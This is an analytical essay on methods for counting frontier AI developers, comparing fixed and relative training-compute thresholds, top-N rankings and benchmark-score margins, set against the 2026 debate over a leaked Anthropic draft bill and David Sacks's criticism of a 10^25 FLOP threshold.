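On October 16, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded the next day with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

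Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei (2026) called for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This time he gave figures, putting the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed cut-off, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that developers of less capable systems would have to follow rules meant for advanced ones, and that rich companies could absorb the cost more easily than smaller rivals.

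Sacks's ratio is plausible for the largest training runs, though a little high on the public evidence. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, Grok 4, is about 50 times the 10^25 threshold. Nesov puts Fable 5.0 at 30 times the threshold and guesses 150 times for Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has postponed to January 2027. But Sacks was describing leading models, and a model can lead in capability without being among the largest. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, means that some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than ten times the proposed threshold. A cut-off near Sacks's own figure for the frontier would work badly for counting developers, because none in Epoch AI's records would qualify at 10^27 FLOP.

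His point about startups is correct for a threshold based on compute alone. If the price performance of chips doubles every two years, a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $30 million in late 2023 would cost about $11 million in late 2026, which many startups can raise.

The June proposal deals with this through its size condition. A startup that spends $11 million on a training run spends far less than $1 billion a year on research, and very few companies that anyone would call a startup earn $500 million a year from AI. The leaked bill gives the same protection only if it keeps this condition. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", which suggests that it does. If so,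 Sacks's complaint applies mainly to large companies that are well behind the frontier. NVIDIA, for example, has AI revenue far above $500 million, but its largest model on the mid-2025 list took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Protecting startups this way would exempt a small company however capable its model was, and Anthropic's own disclosure makes this problem harder to ignore. If good algorithms can substitute for large training runs, a small company with very good algorithms might build a highly capable model while its revenue and research budget stay under the limits. Outsiders would also have to check a company's size as well as its compute, and private companies don't have to publish their revenue.

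McCandlish argued for the lower threshold because using 10^26 FLOP alone could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. He added that relying on 10^26 had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

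The compute figures support McCandlish's point about models. Anthropic says most of its 2026 releases fall below 10^26, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", in McCandlish's words. The figures support him less about developers, because one model above the line is enough to make Anthropic count. McCandlish and Sacks are partly arguing about different things, since Sacks objects to how many companies a low threshold would cover, while McCandlish objects to how many models a high one would leave out. Both can be right, and how much each objection matters in practice depends on what a law attaches its duties to. The testing requirement that Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies to models above a compute threshold. If that threshold were 10^26, Anthropic could count as a frontier developer and still release several of its best models without the test.

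McCandlish also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He reasoned that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models fall between the two thresholds, though he acknowledged that he doesn't know the rivals' figures. The mid-2025 list doesn't support this. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would have added four Anthropic models and at least four OpenAI models. Ten developers with no model above the higher threshold would have had at least one above the lower one, which is a bigger change than any for Anthropic. The list is too old to settle the question for 2026, and the size condition would exempt some of the ten developers.

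Lowering the line helps only for a while. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues very tentatively estimated, a developer in December 2026 could match Grok-3, which was 22 months old by then, with a much smaller run:

4.6 × 10^26 ÷ 6^(22/12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The 10^26 threshold would miss such a model, and the 10^25 threshold would catch it only until about April 2027, when the compute required would drop below 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's framework says that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

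## Counting by distance from the largest training run

Both fixed thresholds go out of date because the largest training runs keep growing. A relative threshold avoids this by rising with the largest run. One version counts every developer whose largest run is within a certain factor, usually ten, of the largest by anyone. The other counts every developer that did one of the largest runs, usually the top five or ten.

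### Within a factor of ten

Under the first version, a developer counts if it has a model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. The largest run on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cut-off is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and five developers qualify.

| Developer | Largest run | Times smaller than Grok-3 | Within a factor of ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
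| xAI | Grok-3 | 1 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 3.1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 8.8 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 9.2 | Yes |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 12.8 | No |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 18.4 | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 21.9 | No |

The largest training runs of the other four developers on the list are between 26 and 46 times smaller than the largest run. The factor of ten is arbitrary. Raising it to 13 would add Zhipu, and lowering it to eight would remove Meta and Google.

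Of the five developers, Anthropic and Meta have weak claims to be counted. Anthropic has two models above the cut-off, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but both estimates are speculative. Meta qualifies only through Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had not released. Excluding speculative estimates and unreleased models leaves only xAI, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's largest remaining training run is then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's is Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, both just below the cut-off.

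Google is included only because of a model from December 2023. An active count, limited to models released in the previous year, would remove Google as well and leave only two developers. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro by then, but Epoch AI has no compute figure for it. Few people would accept a count that leaves out Google for that reason, so an active count needs better data than the public has.

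The rule is also more fragile than a fixed threshold, because it compares two uncertain numbers and every comparison uses the leader's figure. Under a fixed threshold, a mistake about one company's model can add or remove only that company. In its main database, Epoch AI treats even its most reliable compute estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, and speculative ones to within a factor of 30. If Grok-3 took a third of its estimated compute, the cut-off would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and nine developers would qualify. If it took three times the estimate, only xAI and Anthropic would. Errors that large are unlikely for Grok-3, since xAI disclosed a good deal about how it trained the model.

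### How one large run shrinks the count

In January 2025 the largest known run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which put the cut-off at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. At least eleven developers had trained a model with at least that much compute. Nine of them had crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and the other two were Inflection and Alibaba, whose Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

When xAI released Grok-3 in February, the cut-off rose ninefold, and only xAI and Google still qualified. The other nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, dropped out even though their models had not changed. OpenAI qualified again later that month with GPT-4.5, and Anthropic did in May with Claude Opus 4.

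Those nine drop out only if a researcher compares every model with today's leader. The alternative is to compare each model with the largest run at the time of its release. When Inflection-2 came out in November 2023, it had about half the compute of GPT-4, then the leader. Inflection would therefore qualify and stay in a cumulative count permanently, even though by mid-2025 its largest run was a forty-sixth the size of Grok-3. Comparing at release is reasonable for studying history, but a list of current frontier developers has to be based on a comparison with today's leader, and then a single release can remove most of the developers on it.

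The cut-off has probably risen again since. The New York Times' *What are data centers doing?* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, according to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The summary also gives 18 quintillion for GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and a fifty-million-fold increase since, which works out to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. That would make it the largest known run, ahead of Grok 4, and would put OpenAI above the fixed 10^26 threshold, although Epoch AI's records don't place it there.

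With GPT-6 Astra as the leader, the cut-off is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI and xAI qualify, and so does Anthropic if the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is roughly right. No published figure for Google or Meta is that high. Google has very likely trained something larger than Gemini 1.0 Ultra since 2023, but without a figure nobody can tell whether it meets the cut-off. Undisclosed compute is a particular problem for a relative rule, since nobody can calculate the cut-off without knowing the leader's compute.

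The relative cut-off of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is close to the fixed 10^26 threshold and, like that threshold, could exclude some of the leading Claude models of 2026. Dividing by the leader's compute corrects for the growth of training runs but not for differences in algorithmic efficiency between developers.

Reaching a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper every year, but staying within a factor of ten of the leader gets more expensive for as long as the leader keeps spending more. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for the largest training run cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025, and its median scenario has this rising to $200 billion by 2030. If a tenth of the compute needs about a tenth of the hardware, the cost of the hardware needed to qualify would rise from about $300 million, which many large companies could afford, to $20 billion, which far fewer could. A developer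 could use this hardware for more than one model, but it would need access to all of it.

### A forecast built from total compute

Kumar and Manning compared the two kinds of threshold in their April 2025 forecast. They first projected how much compute developers would use for training in each year to 2028, then divided it among models of different sizes. They assumed that compute would continue to be split between large and small runs as it was among notable models from 2017 to 2023. They were unsure how much of each year's compute the largest run would use, so they varied its share from 5% to 50%.

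For the end of 2028, the results were:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, cumulative | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, per year | 14 to 16 models | 6 to 35 |

The last row covers every year from 2025 to 2028, and its median barely changes. To see why, suppose developers use 100 units of compute for training in one year, and the largest run uses 20. Other runs within a factor of ten of the largest use 60 units in total, averaging five each. That makes 12 other runs, or 13 models including the largest.

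Now suppose total compute grows fivefold and the proportions stay the same. The largest run uses 100 units, and the others use 300 at an average of 25 each, so there are still 12 of them. In the first year, only the largest run met a fixed threshold of 20 units. Now every run that would have used at least 4 units that year meets it. Growth in total compute raises the number of models above a fixed threshold but doesn't change the number close to the largest run.

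The forecast is therefore steady largely because Kumar and Manning assume that the proportions will hold. The number has varied more in the past. They counted seven models within a factor of ten in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The average is about 13, close to their forecast, but the highest year had nearly three times as many as the lowest. A drop from 15 to eight would be within the historical range, so it wouldn't by itself show that the industry was becoming more concentrated.

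The largest run's share, s, also limits how many developers can match it. If k developers each do a run of that size, together they use a fraction k × s of the year's total. That can't exceed 1, so:

k ≤ 1/s

This is only a ceiling. The leader might take 20% while nobody else comes close, with hundreds of small models using the other 80%.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for the factor-of-ten rule. After the largest run, a share of 1 − s remains, and every other qualifying model needs at least s/10. The number of qualifying models is therefore at most:

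1 + 10 × (1 − s)/s

When the largest run takes half of all training compute, no more than 11 models can be within a factor of ten of it. When it takes 20%, the limit is 41. Each developer needs at least one qualifying model, so the number of developers can't exceed these limits either. The limit is most useful when the largest run's share is large, because we then know there can't be many frontier developers without having to find and measure every model.

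### A projection built from the largest run

Epoch AI published its own projection a month later, in May 2025. It started from the largest training run and worked down. To get the size of that run, it multiplied the number of chips that developers could buy by each chip's realised speed and the length of training. For early 2025, $3 billion buys about 88,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $34,000 each, a figure near the middle of Epoch AI's price range and including servers and networking. Each chip sustains about 5 × 10^14 operations per second, and 100 days is 8.6 × 10^6 seconds:

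88,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (8.6 × 10^6) ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate for Grok-3. In the median scenario, rising investment, better chips and longer training runs together increase the compute used in the largest run by a factor of about 4.6 a year.

To estimate the sizes of all the other models, Epoch AI then took the historical distribution of notable models from 2010 to 2024, with each model's compute expressed as a fraction of the largest run. It adjusted the distribution so that a chosen number of models fell above a tenth of the largest run, and drew each year's models from it at random. The total number of notable models per year grew by 18% annually in the median scenario, and the number near the largest run grew by 11%.

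Epoch AI also ran a conservative and an aggressive scenario because it was uncertain about investment, the number of models and how many of them would be near the largest training run.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
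| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, as in Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows much faster than the number near the largest training run. The total above 10^26 FLOP rises from ten at the start of 2026 to over 200 in 2030, while the yearly number near the largest run only reaches 11. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP is an average size for a notable model and far below the largest run.

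The two forecasts disagree more about the relative threshold than about the fixed one. For the start of 2029, Epoch AI's median path implies roughly 140 to 160 models above 10^26 FLOP, near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval for the same date. For models near the largest run, Epoch AI's figure of 11 in 2030, worked back at 11% a year, implies six or seven in 2025, about half of Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16. One likely reason is that Epoch AI extrapolated from 2010 onward, a period with a median of only three models a year, whereas Kumar and Manning's data start in 2017. Epoch AI called its historical trend weak, so its conservative scenario uses three models a year.

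When Epoch AI varied each assumption separately, the projected number of models above 10^26 FLOP was highly sensitive in the early years to how many models were near the largest run. By 2030 that assumption hardly mattered, because most models above 10^26 would be far below the largest run anyway. The forecasts for 2026 and 2027, the ones that can now be checked against events, therefore depend heavily on one of the least certain inputs.

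Epoch AI also tested the method against past years. With data up to 2022, the method predicted how many new models would pass each of four high compute thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. With data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. An error of five is small for a threshold that a hundred models pass, but it is most of the count when only six or seven models are expected near the frontier.

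### How the forecasts have held up

Epoch AI projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. Its records listed three: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, with the figure for Claude Opus 4 being a speculative estimate. The New York Times' figure for GPT-6 Astra brings the total to four by late 2026. For the start of 2027, Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 models, and its conservative scenario was ten.

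Some of the shortfall is due to secrecy. Epoch AI based its projection on models whose compute it could estimate, and OpenAI and Google have since released many models without publishing enough information to estimate their compute. If all of those models used more than 10^26 FLOP, the true total could well be more than ten.

But the largest runs also seem to have grown much more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. If they had grown 4.6 times a year from the size of Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest would have reached about 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. If The New York Times is right about GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run was less than a sixth of that, only about twice the size of Grok-3. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on outside estimates. A total of 30 by the start of 2027 therefore looks too high, even allowing for secrecy.

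It is too early to say whether Kumar and Manning's forecasts for 2028 will fail. To reach 45 models above 10^26 FLOP, the bottom of their interval, developers would have to add about 20 documented models a year in 2027 and 2028. They added only four in the first two years, though Kumar and Manning expected most of the growth to come late.

Their forecast for 10^25 FLOP requires much less acceleration. About 20 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came out in the year to mid-2025. If developers kept up that pace, the total at the end of 2028 would be about 103, the bottom of the forecast interval. Reaching the median of 165 would require nearly twice that pace. Nobody has updated the list, so the pace since mid-2025 is unknown.

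The relative forecast can be checked only for the first half of 2025. In those months, developers released four models with estimated training compute within a factor of ten of Grok-3's: Grok-3 itself, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another five models on the list have no estimate, so the true number was between four and nine. Half of Kumar and Manning's yearly forecast is seven or eight, which is within that range, and half of Epoch AI's is about three, which is just below it.

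Training compute in the first half of 2025 was probably more concentrated than either forecast's central assumptions imply. Grok-3 accounts for about 60% of the total compute of the listed models that were released in that period and have a compute figure. Its real share was lower, because the list leaves out small models and has no figures for several large ones. Assuming 5 × 10^25 FLOP for each of the five models without a figure lowers the share to about 45%. This is still near the top of Kumar and Manning's range of 5% to 50%, and more than double the 20% that Epoch AI's median scenario implies. At 45%, at most two developers could have done a run the size of Grok-3's in that period.

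Both forecasts count models rather than developers at the frontier. In mid-2025 the six models above the relative cut-off, including Behemoth, came from five developers. Above 10^25 FLOP, each developer had nearly three models on average. Nobody knows whether those ratios will hold, so using them to convert the model counts would give a poor forecast of developers. Epoch AI named a forecast of developers as a priority for future work. It came closest to one in its conservative scenario, in which only one or two developers still pay for the largest clusters and produce about three models a year near the frontier.

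### The top few training runs

Using a ranking avoids having to choose a ratio. Epoch AI bases its "frontier" label on a ranking, but the cutoff has changed. It adopted a top ten in 2024, and its documentation still gives that cutoff, as does a copy of one of its pages from when its database held about 3,500 models. A later copy of the page, from when the database held more than 3,600, gives a top five.

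The ranking replaced a 2022 definition, under which Epoch AI compared each model with others from a two-year period and picked models whose compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI found the ranking simpler, closer to what people mean by a frontier model, and less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. It also said the ranking was less sensitive to outliers than the method in a 2023 analysis by Lohn, which measured each model's distance from the previous record holder.

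A new model takes only one place in a ranking, however large it is, but it can remove several developers under the factor-of-ten rule. In January 2025, the five largest runs with a compute figure on the mid-2025 list came from five developers: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. xAI's Grok-3 then took first place and pushed out one model, either Anthropic's or Zhipu's, which were tied. Under the factor-of-ten rule, the same release removed nine developers.

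Outliers can still distort the results. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, used far more compute than other models of the time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch AI estimated that the compute of top-ten models had grown 3.3-fold a year since about 2018 with these two systems in the data, and 4.2-fold without them. A count of frontier developers should exclude such systems before ranking, since they aren't general-purpose models.

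The number of places has little effect on the measured growth in compute. Epoch AI tried every number from five to 20 and found growth between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Changing from the old definition to the new one had a much larger effect, since the old one would have given 3.7-fold a year.

How many developers qualify depends on how many models the ranking includes. As of mid-2025, the five largest released models with a training compute figure were Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4. They came from four developers, because Anthropic had two. Extending the list to ten models adds Meta and Zhipu, for a total of six developers.

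A top five can include at most five developers, and often includes fewer because one company holds several places. The number of developers therefore measures concentration. If it falls from five to two, a few companies are doing more of the largest runs. The names also show turnover, as when xAI entered the top five and Meta and Zhipu left it between January and mid-2025. But the count can't show the industry growing beyond five developers, even if fifty companies trained models nearly as large as the leader's.

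A ranking also ignores the gaps in compute between runs. The fifth-largest run had 72% of the largest run's compute in January 2025 but only 11% by mid-2025. Over the same period, the number of developers in the top five fell only from five to four, so that count missed most of the change. A distance rule captures it, but its results swing widely when a new largest run appears.

Errors from missing data are harder to notice in a ranking than with a fixed threshold. If Google publishes nothing about a large run, a fixed threshold gives a lower count, and an observer can see that Google is absent. In a top five, the next model moves up and the list still looks complete. Adding Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra to the mid-2025 list gives a top five of GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5. The list includes three developers. Three of its five models date from the first half of 2025, probably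 because companies have disclosed so little about newer ones.

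## Counting by distance from the best benchmark score

This rule counts every developer whose best model scores within a chosen margin of the top benchmark score. Undisclosed training compute matters much less for this rule, because anyone with access to a model can test it. Google, for example, has published no training compute for its recent models, but they still have benchmark scores.

Which developers count can depend on the test. In July 2024, a rule that counted developers within five points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have included Meta on MMLU-Pro but excluded it on GPQA. A composite score avoids the need to pick one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score, is probably the most useful composite for counting developers because it covers many models over several years.

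### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that three numbers determine a model's score on a benchmark: the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope. A logistic (S-shaped) curve links them:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model's score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The score climbs towards 100% as capability rises above difficulty and drops towards zero as capability falls below it. The slope sets how quickly the score changes. If all of a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, since a model that can answer one can answer most of them.

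On the original scale, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. The formula then predicts:

GPT-5: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3 × 0.65)) ≈ 88%

GPT-4: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 × 0.40)) ≈ 23%

On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, GPT-5 would score 26% and GPT-4 about 1%. Real scores vary similarly between benchmarks. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 78% on a mock version of a school competition.

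In practice, only the scores are known. A computer starts with rough guesses for every capability, difficulty and slope, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the first and model B scores 50%, which puts A one unit above B. On the second benchmark, B scores 73% and model C scores 50%, so B is one unit above C. A is therefore two units above C, although they share no benchmark. Ho and colleagues needed this because they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

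The scale is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. If that relationship still holds, a five-point margin includes models that can complete tasks about half as long as the leader can, and a ten-point margin includes models that can complete tasks about a quarter as long.

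### Two developers or eight

The newest full table from Epoch AI uses data from 1 September 2026. These are the ten developers with the highest scores:

| Developer | Best model | ECI | 90% interval | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 5.2 |
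| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 | 6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5 to 158.3 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4 to 157.8 | 7.3 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2 to 154.0 | 10.5 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 147.2 to 151.9 | 12.3 |

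A margin of five points includes two developers, and a margin of ten includes eight. Moonshot, a Chinese company, misses the smaller margin by less than a fifth of a point, and Zhipu misses the larger one by less than half a point. Six developers are between five and 7.4 points behind, so small changes to the margin in that range can change the count a lot. Any margin from 7.4 to 10.4 includes the same eight developers, so a margin in that range is a safer choice.

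The intervals make the five-point count especially doubtful. If the errors in the scores for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 are independent, the 90% interval for the gap between them runs from about one to nine points. Moonshot has a roughly even chance of being within five points.

An error in the leader's score changes every other developer's distance from the leader. If Claude Fable 5 belongs at the bottom of its interval, GPT-5.5 Pro becomes the leader, the five-point count rises to four, and the ten-point count rises to nine. If Claude Fable 5 belongs at the top, the five-point count stays at two, but the ten-point count falls to six because DeepSeek and Meta drop out. Epoch AI calculates its intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. A researcher could count developers in each version and report the range of counts.

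Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the whole index. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4, and Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models within five points of it. In the September table, GPT-5.5 Pro rises to 161.7, and the best models that the other three companies had in May are between 5.8 and 9.2 points behind. The five-point count for May therefore falls from at least four developers to one, although the models hadn't changed. Every revised score was inside the interval that Epoch AI had given in May, but a count of four published without those intervals would have been badly wrong.

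Refitting can change which model leads. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an Epoch AI table with data from December 2025, but slightly behind it in the September table.

### Who changes status on other measures

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives scores as of 17 July 2026 on a different composite, the company's Intelligence Index. The table below lists these alongside ECI scores for models released by the same date.

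| Developer | Points behind on the Intelligence Index | Points behind on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | 3 | 5.2 |
| xAI | 6 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 9 | 8.2 |
| Zhipu | 9 | 10.5 |
| Google | at least 10 | 7.9 |
| Alibaba | at least 10 | 8.9 |

Six developers are less than ten points behind the best score on the Intelligence Index, and seven are on the ECI. Google and Alibaba meet this cutoff only on the ECI, and Zhipu meets it only on the Intelligence Index. A five-point cutoff would include Moonshot on the Intelligence Index but narrowly exclude it on the ECI. A point doesn't mean the same thing on both scales, but the rankings also differ, with Google in the top six on the ECI and Zhipu in its place on the Intelligence Index.

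Google's result partly reflects timing. Its best model on the ECI in July was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was five months old. Google has since released several Gemini 4 models and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2, so even the September count is out of date.

Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, published one of the few counts based on a score margin. It found four companies with Arena ratings within 25 points of each other in March 2026. These ratings come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic, and DeepSeek was 79 behind.

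These ratings work like chess ratings, so a gap translates into an expected share of votes:

leader's share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The leader gets about 54% of the votes against a developer 25 points behind, and 61% against DeepSeek, which is 79 points behind. A 25-point margin is strict, because it admits only developers whose answers voters like almost as much as the leader's. But voters may not notice a difference in ability that shows only on hard problems. By the end of March, OpenAI had the highest ECI score, with GPT-5.4 Pro, and xAI was 6.5 points behind. On the Arena, xAI was second and OpenAI fourth.

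### A fixed capability bar

Another kind of rule counts every developer whose best model reaches a set score, however far ahead the leader is. For example, Artificial Analysis reported in July that the number of labs with a model above 50 on its index had risen from two in early June to six.

The leader scored 60 in July, so a bar of 50 happened to match a margin of just under ten points. In early June the best score was about 56, so a ten-point margin would have admitted anyone above 46. Some of the four newcomers may already have scored that high. The fixed bar therefore probably exaggerates how quickly other developers closed in on the leader, though Artificial Analysis also reports that the gap between first and second place shrank from four points to one.

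The original GPT-4 is a convenient bar for comparison over a longer period. It scores 126.2 in Epoch AI's September table, which also gives release dates, so we can count how many developers had matched it by any date. The table below compares that count with the number of developers near the leader.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the original GPT-4 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
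| Within ten points of the leader | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Within five points of the leader | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first row is a cumulative count, so it can't fall. Like a compute threshold, its bar is fixed while methods and hardware improve, so more developers pass it each year. Mistral passed it in July 2024 and still counts in September 2026, despite being 20 points behind the leader. The ten-point count fell in 2024 because OpenAI's o1 raised the leading score far above most developers' scores. All the counts are minimums because the table covers only models with at least four benchmark results.

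By the end of 2024, nine developers had matched GPT-4 and at least nine had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the two lists only partly overlap. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI are on both. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft had matched GPT-4 without a known run above 10^25 FLOP. Zhipu, NVIDIA and ByteDance had passed the compute threshold, but none of their models from that period reaches GPT-4's score in the table, possibly because Epoch AI had too few test results for some of them.

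GPT-4's score is uncertain, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Setting the bar at the top of that interval would cut the 2024 count from nine to six by removing Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, but all three had passed the higher bar by May 2025. An error in a fixed bar mostly changes when a developer qualifies, but if the bar depends on the leader's score, an error in that score can change who counts today.

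A fixed threshold works better when the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, because a model with that ability is dangerous whether or not a better one exists. But the threshold does little to identify which developers are competing for the lead.

### DeepSeek's scores and its compute

Rules based on compute and rules based on scores differ most in how they classify efficient developers, and DeepSeek is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5.0 × 10^26, though it labels that figure speculative. By these estimates, DeepSeek's model used about 120 times less compute, yet it scored 146.5 to Grok 4's 147.4. It was within ten points of that December's leader, GPT-5.2 Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2 would therefore qualify DeepSeek under a ten-point score margin,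 but its training compute was below the 10^25 FLOP threshold and far below a tenth of the largest run's.

DeepSeek had almost five extra months in which algorithms could improve, but at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, this would account for only about a factor of two. An earlier pair of models avoids this problem because DeepSeek released its model first. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scores 139.3 with 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 3, released in February, scores 138.7 with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This compute estimate for Grok 3 is lower than the one on the mid-2025 list but still nearly 90 times DeepSeek-R1's.

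Much of R1's score came from training it to reason at length before answering. In the September table, R1 is 6.6 points above its base model, the original DeepSeek-V3. A developer that adopts a method like this early can gain several points with little extra compute.

A developer can also learn from a rival's model. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close partly through large-scale distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants stricter export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the technique works. The compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train the model it learned from.

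Whether copying should affect the count depends on what the count is for. A copied ability can do as much good or harm as an original one, so a regulator concerned with what models can do should count the developer anyway. Someone who wants to know how many companies could advance the frontier on their own has more reason to discount a developer that depends on copying, because it needs a better model to copy.

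### Other problems with benchmark scores

Tests stop distinguishing between good models once most of them score near the maximum. On MMLU, long the standard exam for language models, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which makes it practically impossible to score much above 93%. With a five-point margin on MMLU, the two models would count as equals, even though GPT-4.1 is 11 points above GPT-4 on the ECI.

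The ECI largely solves this by including harder tests. Scores near 0% or 100% have little influence on a model's rating because they fall on the flat parts of the logistic curve, where a large change in capability barely alters the score. The leading models' ratings therefore depend heavily on the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that few models have done well on these, which makes the benchmarks' difficulty hard to estimate and probably leads the method to overstate it.

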